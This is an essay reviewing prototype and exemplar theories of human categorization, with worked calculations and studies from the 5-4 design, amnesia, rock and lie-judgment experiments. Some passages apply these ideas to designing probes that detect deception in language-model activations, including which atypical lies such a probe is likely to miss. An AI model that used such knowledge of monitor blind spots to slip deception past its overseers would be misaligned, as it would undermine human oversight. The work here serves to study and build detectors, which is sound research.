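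Medin and Schaffer treat forgetting as a loss of distinctiveness, which raises the similarity values. If the value for each mismatch rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the probabilities fall to 0.86 for the prototype, 0.76 for the practised item and 0.74 for the new one. The practised item's probability falls most because it depended on the exact match to the item's own stored copy, and that match now stands out less. Hintzman applied a more extreme exemplar theory, in which every experience leaves its own memory trace, to the same kind of task.

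So good performance on an unseen prototype doesn't show that people have formed a prototype. Medin and Schaffer credit Stephen Reed with noting in 1972 that almost every model predicts this result, and that researchers need a specially designed experiment to tell the models apart.

### Five items against four

Medin and Schaffer's best-known design has five training items in category A and four in category B, so psychologists call it the 5-4 design. Each item has four features, each with two possible values. In one experiment the items were cards with geometric shapes that varied in color, form, size and number. In another they were simple faces that varied in eye height, eye separation, nose length and mouth height.

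If 1 stands for the value that is more common in A, the A items are 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and the B items are 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The most typical A item would be 1111, which people did not see in training. The important comparison is between 1110 and 1010. A prototype model predicts that 1110 will be easier, because it shares three features with 1111 and 1010 shares only two.

An exemplar model gives more importance to close neighbours. Changing one feature of 1110 can produce 1010, which is in A, but it can also produce 1100 or 0110, which are both in B. The close neighbours of 1010 are 1110 and 1011, and both are in A. With a similarity value of 0.3 for each mismatch, the sums for 1110 are

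A: 1 + 0.3 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.57

B: 2 × 0.3 + 0.027 + 0.0081 = 0.635

and the probability of A is 1.57/2.205, or 0.71. For 1010 they are

A: 1 + 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.027 = 1.654

B: 3 × 0.09 + 0.027 = 0.297

which gives 0.85. The exemplar model therefore predicts that 1010 will be easier.

The table compares these predictions with the average number of errors people made on each item during training. The nearest-mean margin is the nearest-mean rule's score from the previous section, with its sign reversed for B items, so a higher margin should mean an easier item in either category.

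| Item | Category | Nearest-mean margin | Exemplar probability of the correct category | Errors, shapes | Errors, faces |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1110 | A | 0.42 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| 1010 | A | 0.32 | 0.85 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 1011 | A | 0.67 | 0.90 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 1101 | A | 0.22 | 0.75 | 4.8 | 11.9 |
| 0111 | A | 0.22 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 1100 | B | 0.13 | 0.62 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| 0110 | B | 0.13 | 0.62 | 5.2 | 12.9 |
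| 0001 | B | 0.43 | 0.82 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 0000 | B | 0.78 | 0.88 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

With shapes, the exemplar model predicts the order of difficulty almost exactly, and the nearest-mean rule makes its largest error on 1110. The difference between 1110 and 1010 was statistically significant among the 32 participants. The evidence from faces is weaker, because the difference was in the same direction but was significant only among the 14 of 32 people who mastered the task. All 14 also responded faster to 1010 than to 1110 in a later speed test. The task was hard for most people, and even with shapes only 19 of 32 completed even one run through the nine cards without an error.

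Medin and Schaffer then fitted each model's feature weights or similarity values to the data. For errors on shapes, the rank correlation between prediction and data was 0.99 for the exemplar model and 0.81 for a general additive model, which covers prototypes with any weighting of the features. In the test after training, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.81 for the exemplar model and 0.79 for the additive model. In that test, people put the unseen 1111 in A 94% of the time, as prototype theory would predict, and none of the 32 recognised it as new.

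### What the result says about linear rules

The 5-4 categories are linearly separable. Every A item has at least two 1s among the first, third and fourth features, and every B item has at most one. Counting 1s across all four features works less well, because the A item 1010 has two, and so do the B items 1100 and 0110.

The linear rules from the previous section give the second feature little or no weight. The difference of averages weights it 18% as heavily as the first feature, the covariance correction lowers this to 7%, and the maximum-margin rule lowers it to zero. The items 1110 and 1010 differ only on this feature, so any positive weight makes 1110 easier, and a weight of zero makes the two equally easy.

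People's difficulty with 1110 therefore counts against every prototype rule in which a 1 on the second feature favors A, however unequal the weights, but not against every linear rule. With weights of 1, −0.2, 1 and 0.8, every A item scores at least 1.6 and every B item at most 0.8, so a linear rule can classify all nine items correctly. It also reproduces the human order, since 1010 scores 2 and 1110 scores 1.8. This rule isn't a prototype, because a 1 on the second feature counts slightly against A even though it appears in three of the five A items and only two of the four B items.

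### Categories that no line can separate

If people relied on prototypes or any other weighted sum of features, they should struggle to learn categories that are not linearly separable. *Linear separability in classification learning* (Medin and Schwanenflugel, 1981) compared separable and non-separable categories in four experiments and found no evidence that linear separability was a major constraint on how people learn categories.

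A fair comparison has to keep other sources of difficulty equal. In their fourth experiment, the items had three features, and six of the eight possible items appeared in training. In the separable categories, A contained 110, 101 and 011, and B contained 100, 010 and 001, so items with two 1s belonged to A. The non-separable categories can be written as 100, 110 and 011 for A, and 010, 001 and 101 for B. The average of 100 and 011 is (½, ½, ½), and so is the average of 010 and 101. Any linear score therefore has the same average for both pairs, so it can't put both members of the first pair above a threshold and both members of the second below it.

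In both the separable and the inseparable arrangement, members of the same category share one feature on average, and members of opposite categories share one and a third. But the inseparable arrangement has two pairs of very similar items within a category, and the separable one has none. With a mismatch value of 0.3, the exemplar model gives every item in the separable categories a 0.65 probability of being classified correctly. For the inseparable categories the probabilities are 0.73, 0.77 and 0.62, averaging 0.71, so these categories should be slightly easier. The nearest-mean rule classifies all six items correctly in the separable arrangement but gets two of the six wrong in the inseparable one.

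Medin and Schwanenflugel found no significant difference between the groups in this experiment, a result that was awkward for prototype theories but not strong evidence for exemplars. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, point out that each group had only 16 people and that only 11 of the 32 mastered the task. People learning the inseparable categories were right only 65% of the time, which a single-feature rule would have matched. The materials were also unusual, because the items were photographs of faces and no photograph appeared twice.

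Levering and colleagues repeated the experiment with 270 students, plain geometric shapes and longer training. This time the inseparable categories were clearly easier. Students averaged 80.6% correct on the inseparable categories and 74.5% on the separable ones during training, and 92% and 84% in a test without feedback. Levering and colleagues estimated that the original experiment had only about a 27% chance of detecting a difference that large.

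A pure prototype model can't produce this advantage. An exemplar model can, but so can models that abstract in more sophisticated ways than averaging each category, so the result doesn't show that people store every example. It does suggest that close neighbours in the same category help people more than a straight boundary does.

### Prototypes first, exemplars later?

By the 1990s most researchers who built mathematical models of categorization preferred exemplars. J. David Smith and his collaborators thought the experiments had made this outcome likely. In *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997), Smith, Murray and Minda objected that previous studies had mostly used a few examples of categories that were hard to tell apart. People who see the same nine cards repeatedly may simply memorise which card goes with which button.

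Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, also objected to the habit of testing models only at the end of training, when people have had plenty of time to memorise. They used six-letter nonsense words, with seven words in each category. One pair of prototypes was "gafuzi" and "wysero", and the other words mixed letters from the two. Some people learned linearly separable categories and others learned inseparable ones. For each block of 56 trials, they fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each person's answers separately, because they had found that averaging people's answers before fitting hides individuals who behave like prototype learners.

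They measured fit by the sum of squared differences between the predicted and actual proportions of answers for the 14 words, so lower numbers mean a better fit. Over the first 168 trials of the first experiment, the prototype model scored 0.46 on the separable categories and 0.49 on the inseparable ones, while the exemplar model scored 0.54 on both. By the end of the 392 trials, neither model had a significant advantage. A second experiment ran for 560 trials. The prototype model again had an early advantage, but only on the inseparable categories. Over the last 168 trials, the exemplar model fit clearly better, scoring 0.20 against 0.43 on the separable categories and 0.30 against 0.65 on the inseparable ones.

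To judge whether a gap of 0.05 or 0.08 is small, Smith and Minda simulated 500 learners who used only prototypes and 500 who used only exemplars, and fitted both models to all of them. For the simulated prototype learners, the prototype model's advantage was 0.07, about the same as for real people early in training. This is consistent with people starting with something like an average and gradually coming to rely on individual words. But the study compared only two particular models, and a different exemplar model might have fitted the early answers better.

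### Thirty more looks at nine items

In *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), Smith and Minda analysed thirty data sets from the 5-4 design and concluded that results from this one small structure may not generalise far. Exemplar models fitted the data better, but only because people do better on practised items and exemplar models reproduce that advantage automatically. Other models fitted equally well once Smith and Minda gave them some way to favour practised items.

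Smith and Minda also found that the advantage of 1010 over 1110 did not hold across the thirty data sets as a whole. This weakens the most direct evidence against prototypes, because Medin and Schaffer's argument depended on which of these two items had the advantage, not on overall fit. They added that exemplar theory possibly should not predict the advantage at all.

The arithmetic partly supports this last point. With a mismatch value of 0.3, the exemplar model gives 1010 a much higher probability than 1110. The gap narrows as the value rises, and above about 0.84 the model gives 1110 the higher probability. At 0.9, the probabilities are 0.576 for 1110 and 0.574 for 1010. At such high values, even items that differ on several features count as similar, so the exemplar model behaves much like a prototype model, as the GCM does when c is small.

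Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms, in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, analysed the same data with a model that allows several prototypes per category, each the average of a group of items. The five A items can be grouped in 52 ways and the four B items in 15, which gives 780 combinations. Putting all the items of each category in one group gives the ordinary prototype model, and putting each item in its own group gives the exemplar model. Smith and Minda mainly compared these two extremes, but a person who remembered 1110 and 1010 as one cluster and the other A items separately would fall somewhere in between.

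### Confident answers and broad similarity

Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied to Smith and Minda in 2002. They argued that the prototype model had outperformed the exemplar model because the exemplar model was restricted, and that the result had little to do with how people store categories. Smith and Minda had left γ, the response-scaling parameter that controls how decisive the answers are, out of their exemplar model, in effect setting it to 1.

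Suppose people learning the 5-4 categories put the unseen prototype, 1111, in category A 95% of the time and do slightly worse on the practised items. With γ at 1, a mismatch value of 0.7 gives the right order, with 0.68 for 1111, 0.63 for 1010 and 0.62 for 1110, but these probabilities are far too low. The only way to get 0.95 for 1111 without changing γ is to cut the mismatch value to about 0.1, which raises 1010 to 0.97, above the prototype. Keeping the mismatch value at 0.7 and raising γ to 4 gives 0.95 for 1111, 0.89 for 1010 and 0.87 for 1110. An exemplar model with γ can therefore combine broad similarity with consistent answers, and the result looks like prototype learning.

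A prototype model may not need the extra parameter, γ. *On the adequacy of current empirical evaluations of formal models of categorization* (Wills and Pothos, 2012) describes a version that uses the same similarity and choice equations as the GCM but stores one average per category. Similarity to that average is exp(−c·d), and raising it to the power γ gives exp(−γ·c·d), which is the same as multiplying c by γ. In an exemplar model, γ applies to a sum of similarities, so changing c can't reproduce its effect.

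Nosofsky and Zaki reported that the exemplar model with γ could account for all the results that Smith and his collaborators had cited against it. They also found that it predicted people's answers better than prototype models did when the experiment included new test items. This makes the early learning data much weaker evidence for prototypes, although it doesn't prove that beginners store examples. Adding a parameter nearly always improves a fit, so the predictions for new items are better evidence for the exemplar model than its fit to the earlier results.

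### Patients who forgot the patterns but knew the category

Testing people with amnesia seemed to offer more direct evidence, because someone who can't remember examples should be bad at classification if it depends on remembering them. In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire showed amnesic patients and healthy volunteers forty distortions of one dot pattern, then asked which new patterns belonged to the same category. The patients did about as well as the volunteers. But in a separate task, where both groups studied five patterns several times and later had to pick them out from new ones, the patients did much worse than the volunteers. Knowlton and Squire concluded that people learn categories with a different memory system from the one they use to remember individual items.

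Nosofsky and Zaki answered this argument in 1998, before their exchange with Smith and Minda over γ. They proposed that patients and volunteers both store examples in a single system, but that the patients' memories are less distinct. In the GCM, this means a smaller c, which makes different items more similar to each other.

Their reply needs an exemplar account of recognition as well as classification. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* proposes that a person judges an item to be old if its summed similarity to all the stored examples is high enough. One of Medin and Schaffer's experiments had already produced a result consistent with this. People correctly called a new card new 38% of the time if it closely resembled two training cards, 28% if it resembled three and 24% if it resembled four.

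The nine-feature example shows how blurred memories could harm recognition more than classification. With a mismatch value of 0.5, a practised item has 82% more summed similarity than the new item, so a person could tell them apart fairly easily. At 0.7 the difference is only 15%, and the unseen prototype is slightly more familiar than any practised item, so recognition is almost lost. But the model still classifies the new item correctly with a probability of 0.74 and the prototype with a probability of 0.86, because members of the two categories still differ enough for blurred memories to separate them.

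Nosofsky and Zaki also tested people without amnesia after a delay, which should blur memories much as amnesia does, and found that recognition suffered more than classification. The patients' results therefore rule out neither exemplars nor a separate system for categories, since both accounts predict poor recognition with fairly good classification. Patient groups are also small, so a study can easily miss a modest weakness in classification.

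### What counts as a fair comparison

Wills and Pothos concluded that researchers had made limited progress in choosing between models of category learning. Studies tended to compare a few models on a few phenomena, and often refitted the parameters for every data set. This allows a flexible model to fit each data set well even if its predictions change from one to the next. Wills and Pothos recommended judging models by how many results they get right across a broad range of experiments, and preferred correct predictions about the order of results to small improvements in numerical fit. A success means more if it holds when the parameters change and if researchers can understand how the model produced it.

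By this standard, the 5-4 result is less decisive than it looked in 1978. The exemplar model's prediction about which of two items is easier is simple to trace to their neighbours, but the model can also predict the opposite order if similarity is broad enough. The prototype model can't predict that 1010 will be easier as long as a 1 on the second feature counts towards A, so a reliable advantage for 1010 would have been strong evidence against that model. The thirty data sets did not show one overall. Levering and colleagues' result for inseparable categories is stronger evidence, since it comes from a large sample and a pure prototype model fails to reproduce it.

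Wills and Pothos also favor comparisons between models that differ in only one theoretically important respect, such as the GCM and the prototype version with the same equations. Researchers could compare probes this way by giving a nearest-mean probe and an exemplar detector the same activations, pooling and distance measure. They would have to choose the sensitivity parameter c before looking at the test cases. If they adjusted it for every new kind of lie, the exemplar detector could act as a prototype on one dataset and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the next, and they could not tell from its average score which way of representing deception had worked.

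## When do averages win, and when do stored examples?

Averages do well when a category forms a single cluster and its examples are few or noisy. Stored examples do well when a case's close neighbours carry information that the average loses, as with exceptions and rare subtypes. Psychologists have studied these conditions with simple patterns and shapes, and have also compared the two kinds of model on rocks and photographs, which are closer to a probe's high-dimensional data.

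### Larger categories and longer delays

In *Limitations of exemplar-based generalization and the abstraction of categorical information*, Homa, Sterling and Trepel (1981) taught people categories of 5, 10 and 20 patterns, then tested them on distorted versions of those patterns. Accuracy fell as the distortion increased, but less in the larger categories. The researchers concluded that people generalise from individual examples only when they have seen few members of a category and are tested immediately. With more experience, how well they classify the prototype determines their accuracy. Knapp and Anderson (1984) reported a similar shift with random dot patterns. People classified a new pattern by its similarity to the examples when they had seen only a few, but their accuracy depended on its similarity to the prototype once they had seen many.

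An exemplar model behaves more like a prototype model as a category grows. Suppose any two members have a similarity of 0.3, and a practised item has a similarity of 1 to its own stored copy. That copy supplies 53% of the item's total similarity to a category of four, but only 23% in a category of twelve. The rest comes from the other members, which favours items near the middle of the category because they are close to more of them.

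Homa's group had inferred that a prototype was needed because a pure exemplar model made errors, but they hadn't checked whether adding a prototype would correct them. Busemeyer, Dewey and Medin (1984) tested this in *Evaluation of exemplar-based generalization and the abstraction of categorical information* and found no consistent need for the prototype.

In another 1981 experiment, by Omohundro, eighteen people learned categories of 4, 8 and 12 patterns and came back a week later. On each trial they tried to pick out a practised pattern from two new ones that were equally different from it, one shifted towards the category's prototype and the other away from it. People often mistook the pattern nearer the prototype for the practised one, and did so more often as the category grew. This would be expected if people store a prototype, and do so more in large categories. But in *Exemplar-Based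 Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* Nosofsky showed that a model with only stored examples predicts the same errors, because the pattern nearer the prototype is also closer to the other stored examples. The table gives the share of choices that people made, with the model's predictions in brackets.

| Category size | Practised pattern | New pattern nearer the prototype | New pattern farther from the prototype |
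|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.58 (0.51) | 0.28 (0.32) | 0.14 (0.17) |
| 8 | 0.46 (0.47) | 0.36 (0.36) | 0.18 (0.17) |
| 12 | 0.43 (0.45) | 0.39 (0.38) | 0.18 (0.16) |

The model matched people's choices less well when they were tested immediately after training. People picked the practised pattern about 70% of the time in the category of four but only about 40% in the larger ones, and the model could reproduce this only with an extra parameter for retrieving a particular stored pattern.

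Minda and Smith (2001), in *Prototypes in Category Learning*, varied the size of the categories, how clearly the categories differed and how many features the items had. In all four experiments, a prototype model fitted individuals' answers better than an exemplar model, and prototypes seemed especially important for larger categories and more complex items. Nosofsky and Zaki's objection about response scaling applies here too, so these results don't establish that people stored averages.

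In most of these studies, people saw the same items repeatedly, which makes memorising easy. Homa and his colleagues (2019) removed the repetition. Students learned three categories over 20 rounds of 15 patterns. In every round, 26 students saw the same patterns and 32 saw new ones. An exemplar model predicts an advantage for repetition, because only a repeated pattern can match a stored copy of itself. With a similarity of 0.3 within categories and 0.05 between them, the model predicts a 0.81 probability of classifying a repeated pattern correctly and 0.75 for a new one. But the two groups learned at about the same rate, and the students who had never seen a pattern twice did at least as well on new patterns afterwards. Homa's group thought this severely challenged exemplar models. Hu and Nosofsky responded with an exemplar explanation in *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition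 When Training Instances Never Repeat* (2022).

The dispute about memory matters less for someone building a detector. If a category is large and its members surround a common centre, prototype and exemplar models give similar results, and the average takes much less storage and computation. A monitor also rarely processes the same text twice, so an exemplar detector's perfect recall of its training cases helps little unless new cases resemble particular old ones.

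### Exceptions to a rule

A whale looks and lives like a fish, so a learner who relies on the average mammal will keep misclassifying it. Thomas Palmeri and Robert Nosofsky studied such cases in 1995 with geometric figures. A rule based on one feature correctly classified most figures, but each category had an exception that fit the rule for the other category. In a later memory test, people recognised the exceptions better than the figures that followed the rule.

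This fits RULEX ("rule plus exception"), a model that Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley had proposed a year earlier in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning* (1994). A learner tries simple rules, keeps one that works most of the time and memorises the cases it gets wrong. In the 5-4 design, for example, the rule "a 1 on the first feature means A" classifies seven of the nine items correctly. The learner then only has to remember that 0111 belongs to A and 1100 to B. Chance affects which rules a learner tries, so two people can reach the same accuracy with different rules and different exceptions.

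*Peculiarity doesn't trump ordinarity*, a later paper, suggests that the memory advantage might hold only for exceptions that people must memorise completely to learn.

Exceptions usually take longer to learn. In *Stages of Abstraction and Exemplar Memorization in Pigeon Category Learning*, researchers trained five pigeons and eight people on categories with six features. Each category had a prototype, typical members and exceptions. Early in training, both species quickly improved on the prototypes but scored below chance on the exceptions. A learner that has formed only an average should make this error.

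Early errors on exceptions show that learners simplify, but not whether they use an average or a simple rule, since either should produce those errors. *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* reports that people began with rules, classifying new items by a single feature, and later classified them by similarity to stored examples on several features.

An exemplar model can misclassify an exception it has stored. Suppose a detector stores ten identical honest replies and one lie that is a single unit away from them. When the same lie occurs again, its similarity to the stored copy is 1. With c = 1, its similarity to each honest reply is 0.37, which adds up to 3.7 across the ten, so the probability of a lie is only 0.21. Raising c to 3 makes similarity fall faster with distance and lifts the probability to 0.67. But a new lie halfway between the stored lie and the honest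 replies gets 0.09 whatever the value of c, because it is equally far from one lie and ten honest replies.

RULEX avoids this problem by storing exceptions separately, so that ordinary cases can't outweigh them. A detector could do the same by running a linear probe and separately checking each case against a short list of the probe's known misses.

### Beyond the trained range

Exemplar models have more trouble with cases outside the range of the training examples. Suppose rectangles with heights of 6, 7 and 8 belong to category A, and those with heights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 belong to B. There is one exception, a rectangle of height 9 that also belongs to B. A person who has learned that tall rectangles belong to A, with one exception, will probably put a rectangle of height 12 in A.

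With c = 1, the exemplar model gives the exception a 0.65 probability of belonging to B, and it gives rectangles of height 12 and 50 the same probability. Increasing the height beyond the exception's reduces the similarity to every stored example by the same factor, which cancels when the model divides one sum by the other. If similarity depends on squared distance instead, as in many machine-learning methods, the nearest example dominates more as distance grows. The probability of B then rises from 0.72 at height 9 to over 0.99 at height 12, so the model is most confident where it has no data.

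The nearest-mean rule puts its boundary at 5.4 and assigns every taller rectangle to A. It gets the exception at 9 wrong but extends the general trend. Whether A is the better answer at 12 depends on whether the rectangle at 9 is an isolated oddity or the edge of a region where B's are common, and we can't tell which from the training examples.

In 1998, Michael Erickson and John Kruschke tested whether people classify new figures by a rule or by their similarity to stored examples. People learned to categorize rectangles that varied in height and contained a line whose position also varied. One of these features determined the category of most figures, but a few exceptions had category labels of their own. For new figures outside the trained range, people mostly followed the rule, even when the most similar figure they had practised was an exception. ALCOVE, the neural-network version of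 the GCM, gave the exceptions more influence than people did. Erickson and Kruschke proposed a model with both a rule and stored examples, which learns how much to rely on each for a given figure.

Supporters of exemplar models replied that a single system can often imitate a rule. Nosofsky and Johansen's *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization* gives exemplar explanations for many results that others had attributed to rules or prototypes. Attention weights make some of this possible. If almost all the attention goes to height, two rectangles of the same height count as nearly identical wherever their lines are, and the model classifies by height. But attention to height can't help in the example above, where height is the only feature and the exception is still the nearest neighbour. By 2022 Nosofsky had also combined exemplars with rules for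 such cases. *Robert M. Nosofsky's home page* lists a paper with Mingjia Hu that offers "a mixed exemplar and logical-rule-based account" of generalization in distant regions.

### Bias and variance

Erica Briscoe and Jacob Feldman argued in 2011 that prototypes and exemplars are two ends of a trade-off statisticians already knew, between bias and variance. Bias is error from assumptions that are too simple, and variance is error from the accidents of a particular training set. More data reduce only the variance. A prototype model has high bias and low variance, because it assumes that each category has one centre and averages out the peculiarities of the examples. An exemplar model can follow almost any shape, including shapes that arose by chance, so it has low bias and high variance.

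In thousands of dimensions, sampling error in the averages can make a probe much less accurate. Suppose lies and honest replies form round clouds with a variance of 1 in each of 1,000 directions, and the centres of the clouds are 6 units apart. If the true centres were known, the nearest-mean rule would classify 99.9% of new replies correctly. With averages estimated from 100 replies of each class, it would get about 99% right, and with ten of each, about 87%.

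A detector that copies the label of the nearest of the 200 stored replies gets only about 80% right. Two replies of the same class are typically 44.7 units apart and two of opposite classes 45.1, while distances vary by about 1 from pair to pair. Which stored reply is nearest therefore depends largely on chance. Averaging removes most of this random variation. An exemplar model with very broad similarity would do about as well as the averages, because it would in effect compute them.

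Bias can reduce accuracy just as much. Suppose that honest replies vary around 0 on a single dimension, with a variance of 1, and that half the lies vary in the same way around −4 and the other half around 4. The average lie and the average honest reply are then both at about 0, so the nearest-mean rule does no better than guessing, however many examples it has. An exemplar model with enough examples and a suitable c approaches 97%, the best that any method can do with these distributions.

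Briscoe and Feldman had people learn categories that ranged from a single cluster to several separate ones. People learned some of the extra structure in the complicated categories, but less flexibly than an exemplar model does. The model that fitted them best adjusted how complex its description of a category could be, which put it between prototype and exemplar models.

### Words, rocks and photographs

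Most of this evidence comes from artificial categories, which experimenters design so that the models make different predictions. In 2000, Gert Storms, Paul De Boeck and Wim Ruts used everyday word categories to predict measures such as how typical each member seemed to people and how quickly people could classify it. Similarity to the members that people most often name predicted these measures somewhat better than a prototype did. But the prototype was a list of weighted features rather than an average of those same members, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping examples separate.

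*Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* (Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar, 2020) gives the clearest comparison, because the researchers knew which examples each person had seen. They chose conditions that should have favoured averages. People learned ten kinds of igneous rock, such as granite and obsidian, from nine photographs of each. They saw every photograph six times, took a test, and took another about a week later. The analysis covers the 58 people who completed both tests.

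Each test included practised photographs, photographs of new rocks, and altered copies of practised photographs. To make each copy, the researchers lightened or darkened the photograph, rotated it and changed the rock's outline. The copies were easy to tell from the originals. On average, the three kinds were about equally far from the average rock of their category, so a pure prototype model predicts roughly equal accuracy for all of them.

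In both tests people did best on the practised photographs, then on the altered copies, and worst on the new rocks. They seem to have used their memory of a particular rock to classify another one that looked like it. A prototype supplemented with rote memory for some of the examples could explain the advantage for practised photographs, but not why people did better on the copies than on the new rocks, because rote memory in that model applies only to exact matches.

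Nosofsky and colleagues then placed every rock in a space of 13 dimensions, including lightness, grain size and the presence of holes, and fitted three models to the answers. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each parameter. A lower BIC is better.

| Model | BIC, immediate test | BIC, after one week |
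|---|---:|---:|
| Exemplar (GCM) | 39,952 | 46,921 |
| Prototype | 45,304 | 49,461 |
| Prototype plus rote memory | 41,090 | 47,350 |

The exemplar model beat the prototype model both times, but its lead fell from 5,352 to 2,540 in a week. Blurred memories would shrink the lead, but noisier answers could too. The copies had no advantage for basalt and diorite, perhaps because the rocks chosen for copying happened to be hard to classify. The exemplar model also predicted too many errors on the new rocks, and adding prototypes to it didn't correct this. Nosofsky and colleagues suspect that people had noticed useful features that the 13 dimensions leave out. A related study, Nosofsky and Meagher's *Retention of Exemplar-Specific Information in Learning of Real-World High-Dimensional Categories*, tested which rocks people recognised as old, and the results again favoured an exemplar model.

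Averages did much better on photographs of everyday objects. Ruairidh Battleday, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths collected people's classifications of 10,000 images from ten categories and represented the images with activations from neural networks, including networks trained to classify images. According to Nosofsky and colleagues, prototype models predicted people's choices at least as well as the exemplar model did.

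Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. The successful prototype models for photographs used Mahalanobis distance, which had ten times as many free parameters as the distance in the best exemplar model. The researchers also didn't know which cats and trucks the participants had seen in their lives, so they drew the stored examples at random from the image set.

The representation probably matters too. The network activations that Nosofsky and colleagues discuss come from the final pooling layer, just before the step, usually a linear classifier, that sorts images into categories. Training therefore changes the activations until a linear boundary can separate the categories. This tends to gather the members of each category into a compact group, which an average describes well. The rock dimensions came from people's judgments of similarity and visible features,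 so no training process had grouped the granites closely together.

Probes also work on network activations, but the results from the photographs may not apply to them. Training on labelled cats pushes a network to group cats together. Ordinary training on text doesn't label lies, so a language model's activations for an invented fact and for a concealment may be far apart. Whether one average is enough for deception therefore has to be measured, and the answer may vary by model and layer.

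### Models that add clusters when they need them

Several models avoid having to choose between storing one average and storing every example by setting the number of clusters based on the data. SUSTAIN, which Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004, starts with few clusters and adds one when it makes a surprising mistake. Otherwise, it assigns each new item to the most similar cluster and moves that cluster's centre slightly towards the item.

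The invented lies from earlier show how this works if we leave out SUSTAIN's attention weights. The first honest reply, at (0, 0), forms a cluster. The first common lie, at (4, 0), is closest to that cluster, so the model wrongly predicts that it is honest. The lie therefore gets its own cluster, which the other common lies then join. When the first rare lie arrives at (−2, 4), it is 4.5 units from the honest cluster and 7.2 from the common lies. The model again wrongly predicts an honest reply, so the rare lie starts a third cluster. After two errors, the model has a cluster for each kind of lie, and it stores three centres instead of twenty replies.

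The Dirichlet-process mixtures that Griffiths and colleagues describe can instead start a new cluster for an item that fits the existing clusters badly, even if those clusters predict its label correctly. In the simplified SUSTAIN, an unusual lie at (14, 0) would join the common lies, because their cluster is the nearest and has the right label. A Dirichlet-process mixture might put it in a separate cluster, which would describe the lies more accurately but isn't needed by the detector. SUSTAIN would also add an unwanted cluster, for the mislabelled honest reply at (0, −3).

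Vanpaemel and colleagues' varying abstraction model covers every way of grouping the stored examples. They found that the best grouping differed a great deal across the thirty 5-4 data sets, although the pure exemplar model did best overall. Trying every grouping is feasible for nine items but not for thousands of activations, so a detector would need a shortcut.

In *Abstraction and Generalization* (2020), Zubek and Kuncheva asked whether such flexibility improves classification, rather than whether it describes people better. They compared SUSTAIN, the varying abstraction model and two other adaptive models with a prototype model and an exemplar model on three artificial and three natural category structures. The varying abstraction model did well on structures that called for different amounts of averaging, and so did the ordinary exemplar model once its sensitivity parameter, c, was adapted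 to the task. Adjusting c may therefore achieve much of what a more complicated clustering method does, though the detector still has to store every example.

### How many centres the data can support

A rough calculation shows when it pays to replace one average with several. Suppose a category has n examples, divided equally among k subtypes, with a variance of v in each of D directions. If b is the distance from a subtype's true centre to the centre of the whole category, a single average misses the subtype's centre by about b. Separate averages remove this bias, but each of them rests on only n/k examples, so the squared error from chance rises from Dv/n to kDv/n. Splitting locates the subtypes more accurately when

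b² > (k − 1)Dv/n.

With two subtypes, 100 examples, 1,000 directions and a variance of 1, the right side is 10, so the two centres have to be more than 6.3 units apart. With 1,000 examples, they only have to be more than 2 units apart. With 100 examples, treating each one as its own subtype raises the right side to 990. The formula measures how well the centres are placed, not how many lies a detector catches. A badly placed centre does no harm if the error is in a direction that doesn't separate lies from honest replies.

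A single average is best when there are few examples relative to the number of directions in which they vary, when some labels are wrong, or when the members surround a single centre. It also extends a trend beyond the training data, which helps only if the trend continues. Clusters are better when a category has a few well-separated subtypes, each with enough examples for a stable average. Storing every example is worthwhile when new cases closely resemble particular old ones, as the altered rocks did, and the distance measure ignores most of the irrelevant variation. The rocks had 13 dimensions that people had judged to matter, but with thousands of raw coordinates, the nearest stored lie may be near only because it has the same length or topic.

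## Which lies and harms are atypical, and which probe should miss them?

People are most confident that a statement is a lie when it is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker wants to deceive someone. They are less sure about an excuse that the speaker thinks is false but turns out to be true, or a true sentence chosen to mislead. A probe trained mostly on outright lies may misclassify these cases, though its errors will also depend on its design and on how the model represents them.

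### How people grade lies

In *Prototype semantics*, Coleman and Kay (1981) proposed that the English word *lie* has a prototype with three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of present and absent elements, and gave them to 71 native speakers of American English at a Californian university. They dropped four people and analysed the answers of the other 67.

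For each story, people chose "a lie", "not a lie" or "I can't say", then rated how sure they were that most others would agree. Coleman and Kay combined the two answers into a scale from 1 (very sure it was not a lie) to 7 (very sure it was), with "I can't say" as 4. *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie* (Adha, 2023) lists Coleman and Kay's average scores beside those from later versions of the study, including Adha's own with 102 Indonesian speakers and 81 Mandarin speakers.

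| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | English | Indonesian | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moe denies eating a cake that he ate | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.96 | 6.89 | 6.42 |
| Katerina feigns illness to miss a test, but really is ill | No | Yes | Yes | 5.16 | 3.27 | 5.45 |
| A guest politely praises a party that he found dismal | Yes | Yes | No | 4.70 | 5.25 | 4.42 |
| A fan calls in sick on the day of a game his boss knows about, but really is ill | No | Yes | No | 4.61 | 1.63 | 2.57 |
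| A boy on his way to a pool hall tells his mother he is going by the candy store, not knowing that it has moved | Yes | No | Yes | 3.66 | 5.05 | 5.56 |
| Mary hides a date with her ex-boyfriend by saying, truthfully, that he has been ill | No | No | Yes | 3.48 | 3.22 | 3.26 |
| A nurse mixes up two patients' operations | Yes | No | No | 2.97 | 4.59 | 5.44 |
| A golfer says truthfully who stepped on a ball | No | No | No | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.90 |

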